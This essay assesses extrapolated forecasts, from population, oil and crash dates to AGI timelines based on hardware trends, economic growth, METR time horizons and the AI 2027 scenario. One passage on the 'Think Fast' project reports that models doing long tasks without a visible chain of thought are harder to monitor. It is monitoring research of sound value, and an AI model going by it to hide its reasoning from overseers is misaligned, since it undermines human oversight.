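Johansen and Sornette found the same trade-off. They describe a direct fit to the population data as "highly degenerate", meaning that many solutions have almost the same error. When they fixed the critical time at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, all three curves captured the recent acceleration. Later dates fitted the recent data better and the early data worse. When they left the critical time free, the fit gave 2078, with k at about 1.9.

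The log-periodic formula for market crashes has the same weakness. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, fitted it to Hong Kong share prices before the crash of 1987 and measured how much the fit worsened when they changed each combination of constants. Some combinations affected the fit more than a billion times as much as others. The critical time was among the constants that affected it least, because small changes in the position of the waves could compensate for a change in the critical time.

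Brée and colleagues then created 1,000 artificial price series from the formula, with realistic noise. The average of the estimated dates was correct from about 60 trading days before the crash. But a real forecaster has only one series, and the estimate from a single series had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. With 60 trading days to go, the 95% range therefore ran from the day of the forecast to 120 trading days later. Real prices follow the formula less closely, so real forecasts should be even less precise.

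*Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, which supports the method, concedes that the critical time is very sensitive to noise, but argues that the fit can "lock-in" on the waves and determine that date much better. Brée and colleagues left the waves out and found that the date became only slightly less precise, which suggests that the waves add little.

### An excellent fit with a peak in the wrong year

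In *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, Trevor Jones and Brad Willms refitted Hubbert's logistic curve to the world's cumulative oil production, using yearly data from 1965 to 2016. They tried many values for the ultimately recoverable resource, fitted the curve's other two constants to each, and kept the value with the smallest squared error, 1,922.5 billion barrels. The world had extracted 1,423 billion barrels by 2016, and the curve typically missed the data by about 20 billion. Jones and Willms judged that the fit "looks very good".

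On that curve, production peaked in 2001, but actual production was still rising in 2016. The estimated total was also far too low, since oil already extracted plus proven reserves came to 3,130 billion barrels.

The fit looked good because it used cumulative production. A running total changes slowly, so even a large error in yearly output takes many years to show up in it. For 2016, the fitted curve gives an output of about 24 billion barrels, almost a third less than the actual 35 billion, but its cumulative total is only 3.5% too low. A graph of yearly output would have shown the error immediately.

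Jones and Willms also fitted a model in which reserves can grow as technology improves. It matched the data on reserves and cumulative production reasonably well and put the world peak in about 2052, though they call that a rough estimate. So two models of the same industry, which both fit the data reasonably well, gave peaks half a century apart. The difference comes from model error, which a margin of error calculated from either fit would not have included.

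### Limits that grow

Hubbert's model assumes a fixed supply of oil. The amount in the ground is fixed, but the curve depends on how much people can extract, which changes with technology and price. When the Hibernia field off Newfoundland opened in 1997, its developers expected to recover 563 million barrels over about 20 years. By December 2016 they had pumped a billion barrels and expected to pump another 600 million by about 2040, which is more than they had first expected from the whole field.

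The same thing happened worldwide. Proven oil reserves rose by almost 30 billion barrels a year between 1980 and 2016, even though production kept drawing on them. The number of years they would last at the current rate of production rose by about half a year every year.

The limit on population can also move. Johansen and Sornette start from the logistic equation but let the number of people the Earth can support rise with the population, reasoning that more people develop better farming and medicine. If the limit stays fixed, the population levels off. If the limit rises faster than the population, the same equation produces hyperbolic growth and a critical time. Pearl and Reed assumed a fixed limit and set it too low. Von Foerster in effect assumed a limit that kept rising, and his curve failed because people chose to have smaller families before they reached any physical limit.

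A forecaster can check for this kind of error by looking at past estimates of the limit. If experts have been raising their estimate for fifty years, as they have for recoverable oil, they will probably revise it again.

### People who respond to the trend

Trends also bend because people foresee the outcome and try to change it. Spain tightened its lockdown while cases were still rising, which probably helped cause a peak that had looked unlikely. A forecast is self-defeating if people act on it and prevent what it predicted. Sandberg and colleagues count a self-defeating epidemic forecast as a success, since forecasting is meant to improve decisions.

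That is sensible as policy, but it makes a missed date harder to interpret, because the curve may have been wrong or the warning may have worked. Telling which requires knowing what people did and why. A paper in *Science* did not cause families around the world to have fewer children, so the warning doesn't explain why the 2026 date failed. The 2048 projection for fisheries is harder to judge, because governments in some regions had already begun to cut catches when it appeared, and the publicity may have encouraged others.

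People's responses to a forecast can also bring the date forward. Chipmakers worked to meet the schedule implied by Moore's law, and investors who expected a crash on a certain date would sell before it.

Modis offers a way to tell which events a fitted curve already accounts for. When he showed marketing managers his forecasts, they asked what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He asked how often that had happened during the years covered by the data. They said it had happened many times, so the trend already reflected such launches. Only a kind of event that had not occurred in those years, such as a nuclear war, gave a reason to doubt the forecast.

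This test can be applied in advance, unlike Pearl and Reed's condition of no "serious or cataclysmic alteration". By this test, early case counts from a country that had never had a lockdown were a poor basis for dating its peak. The test is less helpful when it is unclear what counts as the same kind of event. Hydraulic fracturing arguably belonged to the oil industry's trend, because the industry had adopted new drilling techniques throughout its history, but no earlier technique had raised national output by so much at such a late stage.

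### Measures that drift away from the event

A forecaster can predict the measured quantity correctly and still get the event's date wrong if the link between the two weakens after the data end. For example, Farmer and Lafond note that installation and other costs of a solar plant have fallen more slowly than the price of modules. Suppose modules make up half the cost of a plant and get 10% cheaper every year, while the other half stays the same. A forecaster who used the module price as a proxy for the plant's cost would expect that cost to halve within seven years. It would actually fall by about a quarter, and it could halve only if the modules became free.

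The quality of a product can also change. Farmer and Lafond's data include the prices of television sets, which understate the progress because the sets also improved enormously. For electricity the bias can go the other way, because cleaner and safer power stations cost more to build.

Sometimes the counting changes. When Modis updated his curve for American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that officials had revised the old figures by as much as 80%. Castro and colleagues fitted diagnosed Covid-19 cases on the assumption that these were a constant share of all infections, an assumption that fails if a country starts testing more people. In May 2020 Spain stopped publishing the number of recovered patients, so nobody could calculate the number of active cases, which Castro and colleagues had forecast.

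The clock-speed forecasts show that a measure can also stall while the thing people care about keeps improving. After 2004, clock speeds barely rose, but computers kept getting more powerful. Anyone who had used clock speed to predict when computers would reach a given level of power would have wrongly concluded that progress had almost stopped.

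## Which AGI dates came from computing power and economic growth?

AGI has no yearly measure to extrapolate, so some early forecasters extended the trend in computing prices, and some later ones extended the growth of the world economy. Most of their hardware dates have passed or are close, with errors from about ten years early to more than ten years late. Most of their dates for AI itself are still unresolved.

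### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The hardware argument starts with an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work. The forecaster then extends the falling price of computing to find the date when that much power will cost about as much as a home computer. This date is a threshold for hardware only, so the claim that human-level AI will arrive around the same time needs separate support.

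Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take 100 trillion. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

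In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume, and got 10 trillion calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 home computer to reach it by 2030. He later raised the estimate tenfold but kept the date at about 2030 because, as *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains, newer data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought.

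In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Sigmoids behaving badly*, questioned whether the retina is typical of the brain. His rough estimate, based on the links between columns of neurons in the cortex, was 10 quadrillion operations a second, 100 times Moravec's figure.

How far such a hundredfold error moves the date depends on how quickly computing power per dollar doubles. Moravec thought it was doubling every year, in which case the error moves the date by less than seven years. At the doubling time of 3.7 years that the research project AI Impacts found in early 2017, the same error moves it by almost 25 years.

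### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a larger brain estimate and a steeper curve. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second (100 trillion connections between neurons, each performing 200) and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the figure to 10 quadrillion, which he thought was enough to reproduce the function of every brain region. Simulating each neuron in detail would take about a thousand times more.

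Kurzweil also believed that the growth rate itself was rising. In an article for Scientific American, he wrote that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and was now doubling every year. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), fits a formula to twentieth-century machines:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

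Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but S never becomes infinite. (Kurzweil also considered hyperbolic formulas but rejected them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite resources.) On this curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain in 2023 and of ten billion brains in 2049. In an interview in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil put the one-brain date at around 2020, based on the chip industry's projections.

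### Did the hardware arrive on time?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by their precision in bits. At 16 bits, a common precision in AI, $1,000 therefore bought about 88 trillion operations a second. The table compares this with the forecasts.

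| Forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Hardware forecast | Hardware outcome | Date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million before 2010; $1,000 by 2030 | about $6 million in 2004; about $1,000 by 2020 | by about 2038 |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 100 trillion | $1,000 before 2030 | 88% of the target at the end of 2025 | by 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20 quadrillion | $1,000 by about 2020 | 0.4% of the target at the end of 2025 | 2029 |
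| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10 quadrillion | $1,000 by about 2023 | 0.9% of the target at the end of 2025 | 2029 |

Moravec's 1988 forecast did well. He notes that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. Home computers with good graphics cards reached the same speed around 2020, ten years earlier than he had forecast.

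Moravec's 1998 forecast also looks good, but only if specialized chips count. Epoch's prices cover only chips, not complete computers, and Moravec measured general-purpose instructions. A fast desktop processor executes roughly a trillion of those a second, a hundredth of his target. Another commentator in 1998, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, asked whether the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that specialized hardware sometimes helped, but thought the advantage might be fleeting. AI now runs mostly on specialized chips.

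Kurzweil's hardware dates were much too early. For the end of 2025, his formula gives about 110 quadrillion calculations per second for $1,000, more than a thousand times the actual figure. The formula had predicted that actual figure for 2016. A "calculation" in his data is not exactly a 16-bit operation, but no reasonable conversion explains a difference that large. Epoch finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, $1,000 will buy 10 quadrillion operations per second in about 2037, a date error of +14 years. Epoch's 90% range for the growth rate, 36% to 66%, gives dates from 2035 to 2041.

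Moravec and Kurzweil had both seen the same acceleration in the 1990s. Moravec calculated that yearly doubling would close the gap in 20 years, but his published date allowed about 30. Kurzweil projected that the acceleration would continue, but it didn't. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that the world had "kept on schedule". But his 2005 formula gives a rise of about 220,000 times by 2023.

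### Did human-level AI follow the hardware?

If hardware had been the only obstacle, human-level AI could have arrived long ago. By 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 trillion operations a second. Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's estimate of 10 quadrillion in 2011. The largest known AI data center has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That equals about 15 million brains by Moravec's estimate, or 150,000 by Kurzweil's.

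As of late 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still do worse than competent professionals on much open-ended work, and no robot can reliably run a household. So AI is superhuman at some tasks but doesn't yet match people across most cognitive work.

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil thought that hardware was enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and a list of his milestones in Computerwoche includes computers simulating an entire human brain by 2025, which has not happened. Today's leading systems learned mainly from huge amounts of text, using networks that resemble the brain only loosely.

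In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots would match the abilities of increasingly intelligent animals as computers improved. He forecast that by 2010 robots with the abilities of a lizard would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, and that by 2040 robots would match human intelligence. The lizard stage needed 5 billion instructions a second, which ordinary computers passed in the early 2000s. Robot vacuum cleaners appeared on time, but the general-purpose household robot is at least 16 years late.

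In the same article, Moravec said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skills once they had enough computing power to match the whole human brain. Household chores look like such a skill, though he could reply that the robots' computers are still too small or that his estimate for the brain was too low. The lizard forecast had the same problem much earlier, since it failed even though the hardware arrived several years ahead of schedule.

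In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's link between computing power and AI. Moravec had argued that AI stagnated from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second. Hanson asked why, in that case, the field shouldn't fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. He also noted that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on raw speed. Progress in other fields might depend on how much knowledge a program had.

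Moravec replied that a few researchers couldn't do enough trial and error, but that under the conditions of the time, computing power still set the pace. Later events mostly support him on computing power. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by processing text on ever larger computers, so the bottlenecks in knowledge and computing power were closely connected.

Moravec was wrong about who would pay, however. He thought human-level AI would have to wait for cheap machines because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. But a company can train a model once on a very expensive computer and then run many copies. Moravec described this possibility himself, in a passage about training robots at the factory, yet he still based his date on the price of a home computer.

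### The dates that are still open

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, also relied on the hardware trend, though he gave no formula or estimate of the brain's computing power. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens with the claim that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. In another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, he adds that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range has four years left. Because it spans 25 years and he gave no probability for it, one success would be little evidence of his calibration.

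Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for an AI that passes the Turing test, meaning that judges can't tell it from a person in a written conversation. He has a bet on it with software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he says make the test much harder than other versions. His 2024 book keeps both this date and 2045 for the singularity, by which he means that people will merge with AI and expand their intelligence a millionfold.

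The 2045 date depends more directly on the hardware curve. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil expected that by the early 2030s the computers produced in a single year would have about as much capacity as all living human brains. He didn't think this would change human life deeply enough, so he chose the mid-2040s, when he expected yearly production to be a billion times larger.

As AI Impacts points out, it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion. On Kurzweil's curve, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about seven years. He also expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of all human brains by the mid-2040s, but at the current growth rate estimated by Epoch, that won't happen until the 2090s. If something like his singularity does happen in 2045, it will be for reasons other than those he used to derive the date.

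### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the total computation needed to train a mind, rather than the computing power needed to run one, as Moravec and Kurzweil had, and she gave probabilities instead of a single figure.

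Her "anchors" are comparisons with biology. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. She estimated about 10^41 operations for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She put most of the weight on intermediate values, based on how much data a neural network of roughly brain-like size might need.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that hardware performance per dollar would double about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of GDP. Combining these trends with the anchors gave a median date of about 2050.

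She was right to doubt the low end. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train, about twenty times the figure for a human upbringing, but was not transformative. Progress towards the higher anchors, however, has been much faster than she assumed. Her combined trends have effective training computation growing about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. According to Epoch AI, the raw computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, not counting improvements in algorithms.

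Algorithms improved faster too. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so a forecast based mainly on hardware prices leaves out most of the progress.

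Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022, partly because she had lowered the bar to AI that could automate much of scientific research, including AI research. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks, which requires far less computation, would be enough. In a published discussion in late 2023, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of existing remote jobs, or about 2036. Her targets differ, so these dates are not strictly comparable, but her expected dates clearly moved much earlier within three years.

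The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the whole approach was unsound, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn little about one from the other. The range from 10^24 to 10^41 partly supports his objection. Biology alone hardly narrows the date, and the median depends on how the forecaster weighs the anchors. But Cotra made those judgements explicit in her report, so readers could replace an assumption that failed and recalculate the date. They can't do this with Kurzweil's 2045, because he doesn't explain the threshold.

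### Growth modes and random hyperbolas

Another group of forecasts is based on patterns in the whole history of economic growth. Hanson proposed in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the world economy had passed through three periods of roughly exponential growth. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era, and the industrial era was approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each transition therefore made growth about 150 to 250 times faster.

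If another transition followed the same pattern, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought such a growth mode might begin within the next century and considered machine intelligence a plausible cause. The evidence is weak, as he acknowledged, because three modes provide only two transitions to extrapolate from.

The fit has already proved wrong about the current growth mode, industry. It implied that industry's full growth rate, a doubling every 6.3 years or almost 12% a year, would become dominant in about 2020. The world economy has been growing at about 3% a year, which doubles output in 23 years.

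David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with a single accelerating process in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Without its random part, his equation is

dY/dt = s · Y^(1 + B)

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. This is von Foerster's hyperbola applied to output instead of population. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. He added random shocks, which let the model give a probability distribution for the date when output becomes infinite. The median was 2047.

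The model treats the slowdown since the 1960s as a run of negative random shocks, because its expected growth depends only on the current level of output, not on how fast the economy has grown lately. It therefore keeps predicting a return to accelerating growth. This is reasonable after a war or a plague, but not if the cause of the acceleration has disappeared.

Without shocks, the time left before the economy reaches infinity is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. To get there in 2047, the economy had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. Starting from 3% instead moves the date to about 2080. By 2026, the path to 2047 requires growth of almost 9% a year.

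Roodman took the result as a sign that the economy could be unstable over the long run, though he didn't expect infinite output. He thought AI was the most plausible route to another economic explosion. When he added natural resources to the model, it could also produce a collapse.

### Was the singularity cancelled?

Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that the slowdown was more than bad luck. Drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Alexander says growth used to speed up through the loop in Kremer's model, in which more people produced more ideas and more ideas let the world feed more people. In his account, the loop broke around 1960, when people began having fewer children than they could support. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but "tractors can't invent things", so growth stopped following the trend that pointed to a singularity.

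AI could restore the loop if it can do research. Money would then buy more AIs to do research, and their discoveries would produce more money. Alexander notes that the AI wouldn't have to be much smarter than people, as long as more spending bought more of it. He expects some other bottleneck to stop the process eventually.

This account explains the slowdown better than Roodman's random shocks do, and it matches what happened to the population forecasts. Alexander's historical claim is shakier. He says that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome could have extended the trend and got a date in the early twenty-first century. But output per person hardly grew before 1700, so output roughly followed population, and Yakovenko's fit to population data up to that year gave a date of 3130. Alexander himself warns that parts of the argument rely on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye, and that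 the pattern is less clear in British data.

If Alexander is right about the loop, economic history can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The old trend depended on population growth, which no longer responds to output in the same way, so the trend can resume only after something else, such as AI, takes over that role. A forecaster who uses the curve to date AGI to 2047 has already assumed that AI will arrive in time to return the economy to that curve.

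## How accurate are extrapolations of measured AI performance?

Dates extrapolated from hardware trends depended on a guess about how much computing power a mind needs. Forecasters can now test AI models directly, plot the scores against release dates and extend the line. Many of these forecasts look only a year or two ahead, so some can already be checked. Those that assumed a steady rate of progress have mostly underestimated it, while some that expected a sharp acceleration in 2025 overestimated progress.

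### What a time horizon measures

The trend forecasters extrapolate most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes them several times faster than the person.

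Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals took to complete it successfully, except for 21 tasks whose length they estimated. They then ran each of 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task.

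For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its β was close to 1. The formula then gives it a 20% chance on a four-hour task. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length and has no bearing on whether AI progress will level off.

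Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon plotted against its release date. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would have produced very different ceilings.

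### The seven-month trend as a forecast

Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. They called this a naive extrapolation and warned that the growth rate could change. They had noticed that growth might already have sped up, because models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, but they didn't consider such a short trend, fitted to so few models, a robust basis for a forecast.

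The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and extends both trends.

| Time horizon | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 104 days | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | March 2027 | March 2026 | February 2026 |
| 40 hours | April 2028 | September 2026 | by autumn 2026 |
| 167 hours | June 2029 | April 2027 | not yet measured |

The dates extrapolated from the long trend were 13 months too late for the 12-hour horizon and about a year and a half too late for the 40-hour one. These errors would have been larger if the extrapolation had started on the fitted line instead of from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already above it. The short trend's dates were almost exactly right, although the outcomes are rough measurements.

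Maslowski's team faced the same choice with Arctic sea ice. They chose the short, steep recent trend over the long one, and the date they predicted was wrong. So there is no general rule for whether to trust a recent acceleration. Someone choosing between the two AI trends in March 2025 needed a reason to think the faster growth would last, such as knowing that companies had just begun to spend heavily on a new kind of training.

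### A faster trend on different tasks

In January 2026 METR published a revised measure, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including new longer ones, and drops some flawed ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the tasks had changed. Going from a time horizon of one hour to one working month takes 7.4 doublings, so the revision moves the extrapolated date for a one-month horizon about eight months earlier.

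METR needed longer tasks because the original ones mostly took people eight hours or less. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that the new set was soon nearly too easy as well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the new rate. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

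A new update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed in November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that require judgement, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful to METR's staff.

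Two outside analyses have tested how much the trend depends on METR's methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would shift a threshold date by about five months. The doubling time itself would be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which the analysis couldn't rule out.

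Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. For AI models, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard, but difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Leading models crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from measuring progress by task length. Growth stayed fast afterwards, although this would have been a good reason to expect it to slow.

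### Forecasts that have come due

In an early test, a 2021 contest organized by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. They had not expected a score of 50% until about 2025, so the date error was −3 years. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, but by much less. Their errors on the two image benchmarks were small, and progress on one of those was slower than they expected.

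The contest collected judgements rather than fitted curves, but a fitted curve would have done worse. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" extended the trend in scores against model size and calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to score 40%. Minerva had 5.4 × 10^11. It did better than the trend mainly because Google had trained it on mathematical text, let it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts.

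In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, forecast the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of that year. The longest it had measured by then was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

By early March, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her original forecast was much too low, citing Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The November figure of about a working week is already at the top of her original range. If that figure applies to September's best models and the horizon keeps doubling every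 3.6 months, it will reach about 70 hours in December, above her original range but below her revised guess.

A forecast from the research project *Think Fast* failed even faster. The project measured what models can do without a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model that can do long tasks this way is harder to monitor. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on 43 benchmarks. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

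*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from the same project, reports that the model probably reached a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes within months. The full range is 8 minutes to an hour, and even 8 minutes is above the 2028 forecast. The test questions had become too easy to give a precise figure, but Britain's AI Security Institute independently estimated 30 minutes for mathematics. The trend had held for seven years before GPT-6 Astra broke it.

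Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, possibly reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. The best model that month, GPT-5, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. A model passed eight hours about six months later.

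### AI 2027 and its first year

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the most widely read forecast of a sharp acceleration. In its scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

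In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. At those rates, the progress predicted for the last nine months of 2025 took 12 to 14 months, a date error of +3 to +5 months.

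Lifland and Kokotajlo had an incentive to be generous when grading their own forecast, but they used the lower of two estimates. Averaging the individual predictions put progress at 75% of the forecast pace in February, but they thought the average was a worse indicator and chose 65%. Extending the 65% pace moved their takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

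The shortfall was easiest to see in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario's chart showed this horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. No model released in 2025 came close to that. The best score in August on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was about 75%, ten points below the scenario's prediction for that month.

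### The argument over the faster-than-exponential curve

That chart came from a model of progress in which the doubling time itself might shrink. The authors gave this possibility a little under half of the probability. In their version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, an unlimited number of doublings takes

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10D

With D = 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after less than four years. This is hyperbolic growth, the kind von Foerster fitted to world population.

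In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting in part that its forecast depends very little on how capable AI is today. Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes and the target is one working month. With D = 4.5, the curve reaches the target in 28 months. If the starting horizon were a million times shorter, the curve would still take only 43 months, whereas a plain exponential would need an extra seven and a half years. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

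titotal also ran the curve backwards and found that it matched METR's past data badly, and pointed out that the chart shown to the public was not the curve in the authors' code. The arguments for a shrinking doubling time, in titotal's view, were too thin to carry so much weight.

The authors accepted several of these points and revised the model, which moved its dates later. They defended the general shape by arguing that an AI that can do anything a person can do, however long it takes, has no finite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. In a later discussion on *tdko's Shortform*, they said they had also fixed a bug in how the model handled AI's contribution to research. After that, the backward projection looked much better and the prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse.

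The argument about infinity is sound, but it leaves open when the acceleration starts and how strong it is. Cotra offers a more concrete mechanism. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a project that takes one person a year is usually a collection of shorter tasks. An AI that reliably does two-week tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up, which would sharply increase its measured horizon. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task.

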